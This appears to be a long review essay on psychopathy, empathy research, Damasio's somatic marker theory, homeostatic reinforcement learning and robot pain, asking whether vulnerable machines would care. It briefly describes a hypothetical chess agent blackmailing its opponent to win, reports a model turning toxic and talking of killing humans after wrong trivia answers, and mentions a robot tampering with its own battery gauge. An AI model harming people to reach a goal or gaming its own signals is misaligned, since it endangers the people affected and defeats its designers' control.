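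In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair proposed that the central problem in psychopathy is a failure to respond to other people's distress. Many animals stop attacking when their opponent submits, and he thought people have a similar mechanism. When a boy hits his sister, for example, her crying makes him stop and feel bad. After this happens several times, even the thought of hitting her feels bad. A child who lacks this response to crying can still learn that hitting is against the rules, but it may seem to him no worse than talking in class.

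Two years later, Blair and his colleagues showed slides to 18 men with psychopathy and 18 without, and measured how much their skin sweated. The men with psychopathy reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures. These results fit a specific failure to respond to distress better than they fit a general lack of emotion.

Blair also thought that people with psychopathy do not properly distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Nerantzi (2025) reports in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* that some of them told Blair it is wrong to hit a child because it is not socially acceptable. But in 2012 Eyal Aharoni and his colleagues gave 109 prisoners a list of acts and told them how many were morally wrong, so that nobody could do well by condemning everything. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they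 sorted the acts. Many people with psychopathy may know what is wrong without being much troubled by it.

Decades earlier, the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley had thought that highly psychopathic people understand emotional information but do not use it to guide what they do, according to *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*.

Recent reviews complicate the idea that psychopaths read feelings without sharing them. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, with the affective deficit only slightly larger. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and found that psychopathy had the strongest negative link with affective empathy. *Refining the link between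 psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues) combined 477 records covering 142,692 people, and found that antisocial groups were about 0.43 standard deviations below others in cognitive empathy but only 0.11 below in affective empathy. Some of psychopathic offenders' trouble reading people may therefore be related more to antisocial behaviour than to psychopathy itself.

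The results also depend on how researchers measure cognitive empathy. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, people with more psychopathic traits rated themselves as worse at understanding others (*r* = −0.54), but did no worse when tested. They may underestimate their ability or seldom bother to use it outside a test. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* also found almost no relation between prisoners' psychopathy scores and their skill at recognising emotions from photographs of eyes. So the 2023 argument is right that people can read feelings well and still be callous, although not everyone with psychopathy reads them well.

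### Their own pain and other people's

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners for *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*. The men looked at photographs of hands and feet, some in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door. They were asked to imagine that this was happening to them in some blocks and to someone else in others.

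The 37 men with high psychopathy scores showed a stronger response in the anterior insula than the 40 with low scores when they imagined their own pain, and a weaker response when they imagined someone else's. The amygdala, which helps to register what matters emotionally, also responded less to others' pain in men who scored higher on the callous and manipulative traits. These correlations were modest, at around −0.26. The study gives no sign that the highest scorers were indifferent to pain in general.

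When they imagined someone else in pain, the same men showed more activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds when people expect a reward. Decety and colleagues suggest the men may have found imagining this pain pleasurable or exciting. The scans alone cannot show whether they did, because the region is active in many other situations.

Motor resonance does not seem to produce the missing concern either. Decety and his co-authors cite an experiment in which students with more psychopathic traits showed stronger resonance when they watched a needle prick a hand. In another study they cite, young offenders showed little emotional arousal at the sight of injuries, yet their mu rhythm weakened more than other people's, a sign of motor resonance. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* found the opposite for emotional expressions. When 19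 offenders with high psychopathic traits watched faces or listened to laughter and crying, brain areas for movement and touch responded less than in controls. Psychopathy may affect resonance with expressions more than resonance with injuries, but the first two studies show that someone can resonate with another person's injury without caring about it.

Harma Meffert and her colleagues (2013) tested whether people with psychopathy can't share others' experiences or just don't. They showed 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 controls short films of one hand touching another, sometimes lovingly and sometimes painfully. They also did similar things to the participants' own hands, to find the brain regions involved in having the experience. When the men only watched the films, these regions responded less in the offenders than in the controls. When the researchers asked everyone to feel with the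 people in the films, the difference became much smaller.

*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* takes this to mean that people with psychopathy can share another person's feelings but don't do so unprompted, though it notes that an interpretation based only on brain activity is somewhat speculative. The prisoners Decety studied also had instructions, yet their response to other people's pain stayed weak. The wording of the instructions may explain the difference. Asking someone to feel with another person invites him to share the pain, whereas asking him to imagine it happening to someone else may remind him that it isn't his.

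If Meffert is right, being able to share feelings would not be enough to make a machine safe. The machine would also have to share them without being asked.

### Does autism show the opposite pattern?

Writers on empathy often contrast psychopathy with autism. They usually describe autistic people as having trouble working out what others feel but being moved once they know. Alice Jones and her colleagues (2010) found this pattern in a study of 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Boys with psychopathic tendencies could work out what others were thinking but cared less about the feelings of people they might hurt. Autistic boys had more trouble working out what others were thinking but cared more about how those people would feel. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett uses the contrast between psychopathy and autism to argue that moral concern can rest on reason.

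Researchers now have several doubts about the contrast between autism and psychopathy. Bird's scans suggested that the weaker response to another's pain in some autistic people goes with alexithymia, which many autistic people don't have. Alexithymia may also account for part of the lack of empathy in psychopathy, so unusual responses in the two conditions could have a shared cause. In the comparison of brain responses to faces and voices, the 20 autistic men also differed from controls, though less than the offenders did.

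The British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that the misunderstanding is mutual, because non-autistic people are also bad at reading autistic people. He called this the double empathy problem. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and her colleagues had people pass a story along a chain, and found that all-autistic chains kept as many details as non-autistic ones, while mixed chains lost more. A larger study in 2025 did not find that mixed chains did worse. Neither result suggests that autistic people are simply worse at communicating.

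The contrast between autism and psychopathy suggests that skill at reading feelings is a poor measure of concern, since a person may often misread others and still care about them a great deal. It can't show whether concern needs a vulnerable body, because people in both groups have one.

### Where the comparison fails

Jack Henry Abbott, an American convict diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". This description would also fit a language model fairly well, but Nerantzi, who quotes it, points out that the causes differ. She thinks AI systems lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion because they feel nothing at all, whereas people with psychopathy can feel but lack these particular emotions for some other reason.

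This difference is a serious problem for anyone who proposes making AI vulnerable so that it will care about others. People with psychopathy already have vulnerable bodies and care what happens to them, so giving a machine the same kind of body would not by itself supply whatever they lack.

A defender could answer that psychopaths' bodies keep them from learning some of what pain teaches other people. Nerantzi cites a 2016 study by Sarah Brislin and others that linked psychopathic traits to a higher tolerance for pain, and linked that tolerance to indifference towards other people's pain. But someone can tolerate pain and still feel it, and people with congenital insensitivity to pain, who feel far less of it, are not known for callousness. Decety's results also make it unlikely that a dull sense of pain fully explains psychopaths' indifference.

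People with psychopathy also have desires that they can satisfy by making other people suffer. A psychopathic nurse might see exactly how much the cook's hand hurts and still steal his painkillers to sell, because she wants the money and doesn't care about him. A program that only classifies facial expressions doesn't care about him either, but it has no desires that stealing his painkillers would satisfy. Lack of concern becomes dangerous when combined with goals that can be achieved by harming people.

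An AI does not need appetites to have such goals. Nerantzi compares AI agents with the "successful" psychopath, who is controlled and strategic and may do well in business. Designers give many AI agents a goal and reward whatever achieves it, so an agent told to win at chess might blackmail its opponent if that worked. The danger comes from the goal and the lack of any limit on how to pursue it. Giving this agent a vulnerable body but no concern for others would make it more like a psychopath, because it would gain a second goal, its own survival, and people could be obstacles to that too.

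Crable's article gives another reason to doubt that AI behaves badly because it lacks a body. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, says that a few wrong answers to trivia questions can make ChatGPT toxic. When someone told one model that Paris was the capital of Germany, it made racist remarks and began to talk about killing humans. Lulla also finds that models easily take on psychopathic personas, while strongly kind prompts only make them neutral. The models lacked a vulnerable body both before and after the wrong answers, so that lack cannot explain the change. It might explain why nothing in the model resisted the change, but better training might also provide that resistance.

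### What should an engineer copy?

Even if the comparison were sound, a designer would need to know which part of human concern psychopathy disrupts. In Blair's theory, it is an automatic response to distress; in others, it is fear. In 2005 Niels Birbaumer and his colleagues showed faces to ten men with psychopathy and followed some of the faces with painful pressure. The men could say which faces came before the pain, but unlike ten controls, they did not sweat in anticipation. Someone who doesn't dread his own pain may be slow to learn from punishment, or from seeing that he has hurt someone.

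Joseph Newman and his colleagues think the problem is attention. In their 2010 experiment, 125 prisoners did a task in which some signals warned of an electric shock. Prisoners with psychopathy startled less than others when the task drew their attention elsewhere, but about as much when they had to attend to the threat. This could explain why Decety's prisoners responded strongly when he told them to imagine their own pain, and why Meffert's instruction made a difference.

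Another possibility is that people with psychopathy notice suffering but give it little weight. In Decety's study, when prisoners with high psychopathy scores imagined their own pain, activity in the amygdala rose and fell with activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps people compare outcomes. When they imagined someone else's pain, activity in one region tended to rise as activity in the other fell. Prisoners with low scores showed the reverse pattern. This is only a correlation between brain regions, but it fits the idea that people with psychopathy don't weigh another person's pain in the usual way.

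| What psychopathy may disrupt | What an engineer might build | Would it need a body that can be harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing feelings | Internal states that match other people's | Perhaps, if the machine must really feel them |
| Responding to distress | A signal that interrupts an action when someone shows distress | No |
| Fear learning | Avoidance of actions that have led to harm | Only if the machine must learn from harm to itself |
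| Attention | A habit of checking how people are, whatever the task | No |
| Valuing others | Other people's welfare as one of the machine's own goals | No |

Several of these could be true at once, and psychopathy may not have the same cause in everyone. Most of the remedies do not require vulnerability. One could object, as the constitutive argument does, that a machine with all of them would still feel nothing and so would not really care. Research on psychopathy does not support this argument, because everyone in these studies can feel.

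### Training compassion without shared distress

The training studies by Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and their colleagues suggest aiming at concern directly. In the 2014 study, about fifty people watched films of others suffering before and after each stage of training. One group first practised sharing the suffering. Their mood worsened, and activity increased in their anterior insula and part of their cingulate cortex. The same group then practised compassion by thinking of someone they loved and extending their warm wishes for that person to strangers. Their mood recovered, and activity increased in a different network that included the ventral striatum and part of the orbitofrontal cortex. A comparison group trained their memory instead.

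Compassion training increased activity in the ventral striatum while people watched others suffer, and Decety found more activity there in psychopathic prisoners when they imagined others in pain. Evidently, we can't infer from activity in this region alone whether someone is feeling kindness or cruelty.

The study's results may have been affected by the order of training, because everyone in the first group practised empathy before compassion. They also knew what they were practising, and may have reported the feelings they thought they ought to have. Other studies measured behaviour. In one by Susanne Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer (2011), people played a computer game in which they could use their own resources to help another player reach a treasure. Those who had taken a short compassion course helped more than those who had trained their memory.

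A larger project led by Singer compared different kinds of mental training over nine months. Anne Böckler and her colleagues reported in 2018 that a three-month course in care and compassion made people more generous, while a course in taking other people's perspectives did not. This supports the 2023 argument's claim that cognitive empathy is not enough, but it counts against the idea that shared pain must be what is missing.

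A hospital robot built as Damasio proposes might register a patient's burn as damage to its own arm. It could reduce the damage signal by treating the burn or by staying away from the burns ward, much as a person distressed by someone's suffering may look away. A robot that valued the patient's recovery for its own sake would gain nothing by staying away. Experiments with simulated agents can compare the two designs, but they can't show whether either agent feels anything.

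People who learn compassion in these courses have bodies and already love somebody, advantages that a machine may lack. In the first exercise they picture that person's face, and the training then extends the concern they already feel. An engineer would have to create that first concern in some other way, and these studies do not show how.

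## Does value begin in keeping a body alive?

People who learn compassion start from somebody they already love, so anyone building a caring machine has to explain where its first concern would come from. Antonio Damasio thinks feelings, and eventually everything we value, grew out of every living thing's need to keep its temperature, water and energy within certain limits. His best-known evidence is narrower and concerns how people with a particular brain injury make decisions.

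### How a feeling could guide a choice

The patient EVR, whom Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994), lost much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, to a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on tests of reasoning, memory and attention, and could solve social problems and ethical dilemmas on paper as well as anyone. But in his own life he chose unsuitable friends and business partners and did not learn from his mistakes. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes further tests in which patients like him reacted abnormally to emotional material but not to neutral material. Damasio concluded that they chose badly because their feelings no longer guided them. His group called the condition "acquired sociopathy" because it resembles a mild form of sociopathy.

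According to the somatic marker hypothesis, the brain links kinds of situations with the bodily states they produced. Suppose a woman once lent money to a charming cousin who never repaid it, and her stomach tightened when she realised it was gone. When the cousin asks again, her ventromedial cortex brings back some of that bodily state before she has worked anything out. This feeling, the somatic marker, steers her away from the loan, perhaps without her noticing, and leaves her fewer options to reason about. Elliot had to reason about all his options, so he either dithered or picked one that most people would have dismissed at once.

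The marker can reach the brain in two ways. In the "body loop", the stomach tightens and the brain senses it. In the "as-if loop", which is faster, brain regions that represent the body act as if the stomach had tightened.

### Four decks of cards

Elliot's trouble did not show up in ordinary laboratory tests, so Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, invented a card game that became known as the Iowa Gambling Task. The player gets $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins something, and some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the penalties in advance or when the game will end. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the amounts card by card, and the first ten cards of each deck come to this:

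| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, between $150 and $350 | $250 lost |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $250 lost |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | $250 won |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $250 won |

The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, liked A and B at first, and then moved to C and D. Elliot and patients with similar injuries kept going back to A and B. After a heavy loss they avoided the deck for a few turns, as healthy people did, and then returned to it. Nine people with damage in other parts of the brain played normally. Elliot took the test three more times over the following months and never improved.

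In *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (Bechara, Tranel and colleagues, 1996), the Iowa group added a measure of skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Both healthy players and patients sweated after they won or lost. As the game went on, healthy players, but not patients, also began to sweat before they drew a card, and they sweated more before drawing from a bad deck.

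A year later the researchers periodically interrupted the game to ask players what they thought was going on. Healthy players seemed to favour the good decks, and to sweat before touching the bad ones, while they still had no idea which was which. About 30% of them never worked the game out but played well anyway. Half of the patients worked it out but kept choosing the bad decks. They resemble the prisoners with psychopathy who can say which acts are wrong without being much troubled by them, although the patients were harming only themselves.

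### What did the players know?

The claim that the body knew first depends on the players not yet knowing. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that vague questions such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on" had missed much of what players knew. They asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one. When the students chose well, they could nearly always give figures that justified the choice. They reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Another 20 students answered the original questions and played about equally well, so the detailed questions had probably not taught the first group the right strategy.

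If players know which decks are bad, that knowledge may make them sweat. Maia and McClelland claim to have shown that unconscious signals aren't needed to explain how people play, but they don't claim to have ruled them out.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, pointed out that this repeat of their experiment had not included patients or measured skin conductance. They also said their theory required only that emotional signals assist thinking, whether or not the person is aware of them. Dunn and colleagues call this a retreat, and think it makes the theory hard to tell apart from its rivals. A later review, *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, still says the theory holds that emotion comes before explicit knowledge and helps to produce it.

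Fernie and Tunney (2013) measured both knowledge and sweating in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*. Their players did well, but they didn't sweat more before drawing from one kind of deck than from the other at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, which summarises that result, used a choice task with changing payoffs and also found no support for the theory. Most earlier studies that measured skin conductance had found a difference between decks, so the effect isn't a chance result from one laboratory, but it now looks much less dependable than it did in the 1990s.

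Even where the difference appears, its meaning is unclear, because the bad decks have both the biggest wins and the biggest losses. In 2002 Iris Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. People then sweated more before choosing the good decks, but kept choosing them. They may have been reacting to the size of the stakes. Damasio's group replied that a marker can be favourable as well as unfavourable. That is consistent with the theory, but it means a player could not use sweat alone to decide whether to draw a card.

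A simpler explanation of how the patients played is that they may have trouble abandoning a habit that used to pay, even when they know it has stopped paying. Deck B pays $100 a card for some time before it takes away $1,250, so everyone first learns that it is good. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people.

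### Playing without the body's feedback

A more direct test is to study people whose brains receive less information from their bodies. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) reports that patients with pure autonomic failure, who lack automatic responses such as sweating, did as well as healthy people on the gambling task, on recognising facial expressions and on working out what others think. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions to people. According to Dunn and colleagues, the six patients actually did better than the comparison group on the gambling task, so the small sample can't explain the lack of a deficit.

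People whose spinal cords had been cut at the neck also played normally. The main contrary result is that 20 patients with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces the signals reaching the brain from the body, were mildly impaired. When Dunn and colleagues wrote, however, the Iowa laboratory had published that study only as conference abstracts.

Defenders can appeal to the as-if loop, because autonomic failure begins in middle age. By then the brain has had decades to learn what a tightening stomach feels like and may no longer need signals from the stomach. However, scans of 15 patients with autonomic failure showed less grey matter in the insula and anterior cingulate, two of the regions the as-if loop is supposed to use. Dunn and colleagues add that some bodily signals always survive, such as those from hormones or facial muscles, which makes a test that the theory could fail almost impossible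 to design.

The as-if loop also weakens the case against machines. If a brain can choose well by using a model of a body's reactions, an AI system might do so too. Human brains could plausibly have learned that model only from a real body, but that doesn't show that a body must keep supplying the signals.

### Beings that can cease to exist

Damasio's larger idea, that value begins with staying alive, doesn't depend on measurements of sweat. The philosopher Hans Jonas had already worked out a version of it in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). Unlike a stone, an organism must keep replacing the matter it is made of, through eating, breathing and excreting, or it dies. It therefore needs things from the world around it, and Jonas thought concern begins with that need. Food is good for a mouse and poison is bad for it whatever anybody else thinks, because the mouse exists only as long as it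 keeps this process going. Jonas contrasted organisms with machines that steer themselves by feedback, which exist just as securely when they are switched off.

The enactivists, philosophers and scientists who think that minds grow out of the activity of living things, developed the idea further. The biologist Francisco Varela used the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar is food only because the bacterium can metabolize it. Ezequiel Di Paolo describes living systems as precarious, meaning that each process in them would run down without the others. The heart, for instance, needs oxygen from the lungs, and the lungs need blood from the heart.

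A candle flame seems to be precarious in much the same way. It melts the wax it burns and draws in the air it needs, and it goes out if either process stops, yet nothing matters to a flame. Di Paolo answers that an organism must also be adaptive, meaning that it detects when its condition is getting worse and does something about it. That excludes the flame but includes bacteria, and few people believe that a bacterium minds dying. Jonas and the enactivists explain well how things can be good or bad *for* a being. Whether those things matter *to* it seems to depend on whether it feels anything, and precariousness doesn't obviously guarantee feeling.

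Many things that matter to people have nothing to do with their survival. A woman with a week to live may care a great deal about who will water her garden next summer. Jonas could reply that she cares about this only because her ancestors had to find food and avoid danger. That may be true, but it would only explain where human concern came from, and something with a different history might have come to care by another route.

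John Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn, and giving a damn in his sense takes more than metabolism. He made the complaint in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), a paper on what it takes to follow a story. One of his examples is a fable in which a snake kills a farmer's son and the farmer chops off part of the snake's tail. When the farmer later proposes peace, the snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. Haugeland thought that readers understand such a story through their sense of what such a loss would be like, and that computers have no lives in which anything could be lost.

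Language models can now explain the fable, so the complaint was wrong as a prediction about reading comprehension, but this doesn't affect its claim about caring. Haugeland thought computers lacked a stake in how their own lives go. That stake includes pride, shame and friendship as well as safety, so a robot wouldn't acquire all of that by having a battery that can run flat.

### Building machines that can come to harm

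In "Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines" (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio propose making robots easier to damage, although engineers usually try to make them tougher. A robot's body would be made of soft material with sensors spread through it, so that the robot could detect being pressed, stretched or torn as a change in its own condition. It would use machine learning to connect what it sees and hears with the internal states it has to keep in balance. It might learn, for example, that brushing against a sharp edge is often followed by a leak. Man and Damasio hope such a machine would have an equivalent of feelings that it could use to judge how things were going for it. They are more cautious about whether it would have conscious experience like ours.

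Crable reports that Damasio has received a US patent for the idea, and that AI with a built-in sense of vulnerability may still be some way off. Researchers have so far built parts of the proposal, mostly in simulation. In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven described a neural network that sorted pictures of digits or clothes. Its classifications could raise or lower its own learning rate, so a mistake could leave it less able to learn. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which kind of picture, this network adapted better than an ordinary one. In 2024 Naoto Yoshida and others reported on a simulated walking robot that had to regulate its energy and the temperature of its motors. It learned to go to food, to rest when the motors overheated, and to shiver when they were cold. Other engineers are working on the soft body, including robot skin that detects damage.

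These experiments give some support to the practical half of the proposal, since having something to regulate can make a machine more adaptable. They provide no evidence that anything matters to the machine.

### Drive and reward

Yoshida's robot used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns to get more reward. Normally a designer decides what earns a reward. For example, a cleaning robot might get one point for each piece of litter it picks up.

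Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2011 that the reward should come from the agent's internal state instead. Their method, homeostatic reinforcement learning, starts from a set point, the value at which an internal state ought to be. The drive, *D*, measures how far the state is from the set point. In the form given by Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, the reward for moving from one moment to the next is

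*r* = β(*D*ₜ − *D*ₜ₊₁),

where *D*ₜ is the drive before the step, *D*ₜ₊₁ is the drive after it, and β is a positive number that sets the scale. The agent gains by reducing its drive.

Suppose *D* is the square of the distance from the set point and β is 1. A hungry agent is 3 units short of energy, and a meal brings it to 1 unit short. Its drive falls from 9 to 1, so the reward is 9 − 1 = 8. Eating 1 more unit brings it to the set point, for a reward of 1 − 0 = 1. Another unit takes it past the set point, for a reward of 0 − 1 = −1. Food is therefore most rewarding when the agent is hungriest, and the reward is negative when the agent is already full.

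An agent that got a fixed point for every meal would have no reason to stop eating. A designer could add a rule against overeating, but would then need another for overheating, and so on. The drive formula builds these limits in. It also prevents an agent from gaining extra reward by starving itself before a meal. Over any series of steps, the intermediate drives cancel out, and the total reward is β(*D* at the start − *D* at the end). An agent that goes from 1 unit short to 3 units short loses 8, then gains 8 by returning to 1 unit short. Most reinforcement learners also give later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones, so an agent that did this would end up worse off.

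A designer still chooses the set point and decides what *D* measures. The same formula would work if *D* were the difference between a room's temperature and 20°C, and the agent would then be a learning thermostat. Yoshida and Man therefore require that the agent's ability to function depend on the states it regulates. They define vulnerability as a loop in which a worsening internal state makes it harder for the agent to correct that state. For instance, a robot low on power moves slowly and so takes longer to reach its charger.

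The loop makes the agent more like Jonas's mouse, and it makes some kinds of cheating dangerous to the agent. If a robot tampered with its battery gauge so that it always read full, its drive would stay at zero until the battery ran out. In a simulation, though, a programmer has also written the loop and can restart the agent whenever it dies. The equations describe how a being would behave if its own condition mattered to it, but a being could satisfy them just as well if nothing mattered to it.

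### From one's own need to someone else's

Even if Damasio and Jonas are right, and a machine with a soft body and the right drives would mind what happened to it, nothing in those drives refers to anybody else. If the nurse worked like this, *D* would record her own hunger, temperature and injuries, and the cook's burn would not change it. She would have a reason to treat him if he was about to make her lunch, but not after she had eaten.

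The gambling task has the same limitation. The players won and lost only their own play money, so even if somatic markers explained everything they did, the experiments would show only how feelings help people look after themselves.

Supporters of vulnerable machines generally recognise the problem. Man and Damasio suggest two rules for a well-behaved robot, that it should feel good and that it should feel empathy. The second rule would hardly be needed if it followed from the first. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that after explaining an agent's drive to preserve itself, they must still explain why it should extend to others. In Yoshida and Man's simplest simulation, the agent regularly shared food only after they built in concern for its partner by adding the partner's drive to its own.

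Keeping a body alive can put one being in conflict with another. A fox has to eat, so the death of a rabbit is good for it.

Jonas did not try to derive morality from metabolism alone. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), his main example of an obligation is the duty to look after a newborn baby. He says the baby's breathing is enough to show the people around it that they have this duty, and he thought anyone who looked at the baby would see it. But a creature whose only understanding of need was its own hunger could look at the baby and see no duty to help.

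## Can a robot be given pain?

A cook who touches a hot pan usually snatches his hand away before it hurts. Nerve endings in his skin detect the heat, and his spinal cord triggers the movement without input from his brain. Then the burn starts to hurt, and for the next week he grips his knives differently and lets someone else drain the pasta.

Pain has at least four parts. The body detects damage or the threat of it, which physiologists call nociception. A reflex protects the body. A lasting state changes what the person pays attention to and does. And it feels bad. Engineers have built the first two parts into robots, and some of the third. Nobody has shown that any robot has the bad feeling, which is the part that matters most to people who think only a being that can suffer can care.

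### Pain that doesn't bother people

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described patients with brain damage who reacted strangely to injury. One laughed, said that it hurt, and held out a hand for more. The condition, called pain asymbolia, usually follows damage in or near the insula.

Griffith and Kind (2023) review the later cases in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues pricked and pinched six patients, applied heat, and threatened them with slaps and with needles to the eyes. The patients hardly flinched and never got angry, and some laughed. Three also took a test of how much electric current they could bear. They first called the current painful at an average of 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people, but the gap between that level and the most they could bear was over 600% greater than in the healthy group.

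The philosopher Nikola Grahek concluded that these patients have pain without its painfulness. Aydede's *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, a review of Grahek's book of the same name, explains that for Grahek such a patient feels pain but is not "in pain". Klein argues in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that the patients have ordinary pain but have lost the capacity to care about their bodies. This would also explain why they didn't flinch before the needles touched them.

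Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients feel pain. Many of the patients had trouble understanding or using language, and the doctors sometimes asked leading questions. One woman said that the pinprick hurt, but that she didn't know what it really was and that maybe it was her heart. Others denied feeling pain. Duval and Klein (2025) reply that asymbolics do feel pain. The threshold test supports them, since patients who had lost the concept of pain would be unlikely to pick nearly the same threshold as healthy people, though three patients is a very small sample.

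If the usual interpretation is right, someone can detect an injury, and even call it painful, without minding it. Klein's version also implies that a pain signal would bother a robot only if the robot already cared about its body, so engineers could not create that care just by adding the signal.

### Robots that pull away

Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, modelled the nerve signals that can lead to pain and explicitly left out pain as an emotional experience. Their simulated skin is two centimetres thick and full of artificial neurons. When something presses on a neuron, it fires for a fixed time, then rests before it can fire again. An object that pushes in deeper sets off more neurons. The controller combines this firing with signals for pressure, speed and repeated contact, and sorts each contact into one of four classes: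 no pain, light, moderate or severe.

The joints of the robot arm behave like springs. Leaving out damping and gravity, the torque on a joint is

torque = *K*(*q*₀ − *q*) + *p*,

where *q* is the joint's present angle, *q*₀ is the angle it is trying to reach, *K* is its stiffness and *p* is an extra push. Pressure on the skin moves *q*₀ away from whatever is pressing. Repeated contact raises *K*, and deep or fast contact raises *p*. With *K* at 500 newton metres per radian, which was the starting value in the tests, moving *q*₀ by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) adds 50 newton metres of torque.

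A harmless touch doesn't interrupt the arm's task. In light pain, the arm retreats smoothly. In moderate pain, it retreats faster and further, and takes longer to come back. In severe pain, it stops the task and goes limp, supporting only its own weight, and can't start again until a person helps it.

Kuehn and Haddadin tried this on an industrial arm with a touch sensor at the tip, using the sensor's pressure readings in place of the simulated nerve signals. When someone pressed the sensor with a finger, the arm responded as designed at each level of pain. When the arm brushed a plastic cup of boiling water, it moved every joint by 5 degrees and waited four seconds before returning. Their recordings of the arm's movements and stiffness show that the reflex works, but not how much damage it would prevent.

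Newer electronic skins do more of this work in the skin itself. In December 2025 a team led by Yu Xinge published a design that detects both painful contact and injury, as reported in City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025). This neuromorphic skin imitates nerves by turning pressure into trains of electrical pulses. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a thesis from the same university, gives its force resolution as 10 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a paper clip. Excessive pressure triggers a movement without involving the robot's central processor.

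The skin detects injury differently. Koetsier explains in *Scientists Give Robots Skin With Pain Sensations And Human-Like Reflexes* that the skin's modules constantly signal that they are "alive", so the robot can locate a damaged module when its signal stops. The owner can then swap the damaged patch for a new one, which attaches with magnets. According to the science journalist Whalen, the skin still has trouble when something touches it in several places at once. Omnicuris describes a different pain-sensing skin that can heal itself.

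These skins detect damage, and the Hong Kong skin also has a reflex. The cook's burn keeps affecting him after the pan is gone, which requires some kind of memory. Nanyang Technological University (2020) announced artificial pain receptors made from memtransistors, electronic devices that both store and process information, so that a robot could learn which contacts do damage. In *A Bioinspired Artificial Injury Response System Based on a Robust Polymer Memristor*, Xu, Cho and colleagues used a similar component to imitate pain, signs of injury, and healing.

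But a record of an injury changes nothing unless the robot uses it to decide what to do. A robot with a cracked wrist might have to carry lighter loads, or abandon a job it would otherwise have finished. The slow return of Kuehn and Haddadin's arm is a small step towards such behaviour, and Yoshida's simulated walker came closer by stopping to rest when its motors overheated.

### Asada's route from pain to sympathy

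Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, wants robots to acquire empathy in stages, as children do, through having a body and interacting with people. He calls this affective developmental robotics. He contrasts it with the usual method, in which a designer specifies each empathic response and the robot can't easily extend it to new situations.

*Towards Artificial Empathy* (Asada, 2014) begins with emotional contagion, in which a robot catches someone's emotional state without knowing what caused it. As the robot learns to tell itself from others, it can share a person's feeling while knowing that the feeling is theirs, and work out the reason for it. For sympathy, it must also control its own emotions, so that it can recognise someone's distress without being distressed itself. *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots* (Asada, 2019)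 puts a pain system at the start of this sequence. The robot would first feel pain of its own, then use something like mirror neurons to feel the pain of others, and eventually behave morally.

Asada's group has built a soft sensor for the first step. It contains a disc full of iron particles above four flat coils. Pressing the sensor moves the disc, which changes the coils' electrical properties, and these changes are used to calculate the force in three directions. A hammer blow produces a much sharper signal than a rubbing finger. Science News' *Linking sense of touch to facial movement inches robots toward ‘feeling’ pain* reports that researchers have connected touch sensors of this kind to a robot that can signal emotions. One such robot is Affetto, which looks like a child's head. People can see from a grimace that something has hit the robot, but a designer could produce the same grimace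 in a robot that felt nothing.

For the mirror-like step, Yukie Nagai and her colleagues gave a robot blurred vision that gradually sharpened. At first it couldn't distinguish its own movements from another's, so it learned to connect both with its own motor commands. It kept these connections after its vision improved, and could then imitate what it saw. Asada acknowledges that this models imitation, not empathy.

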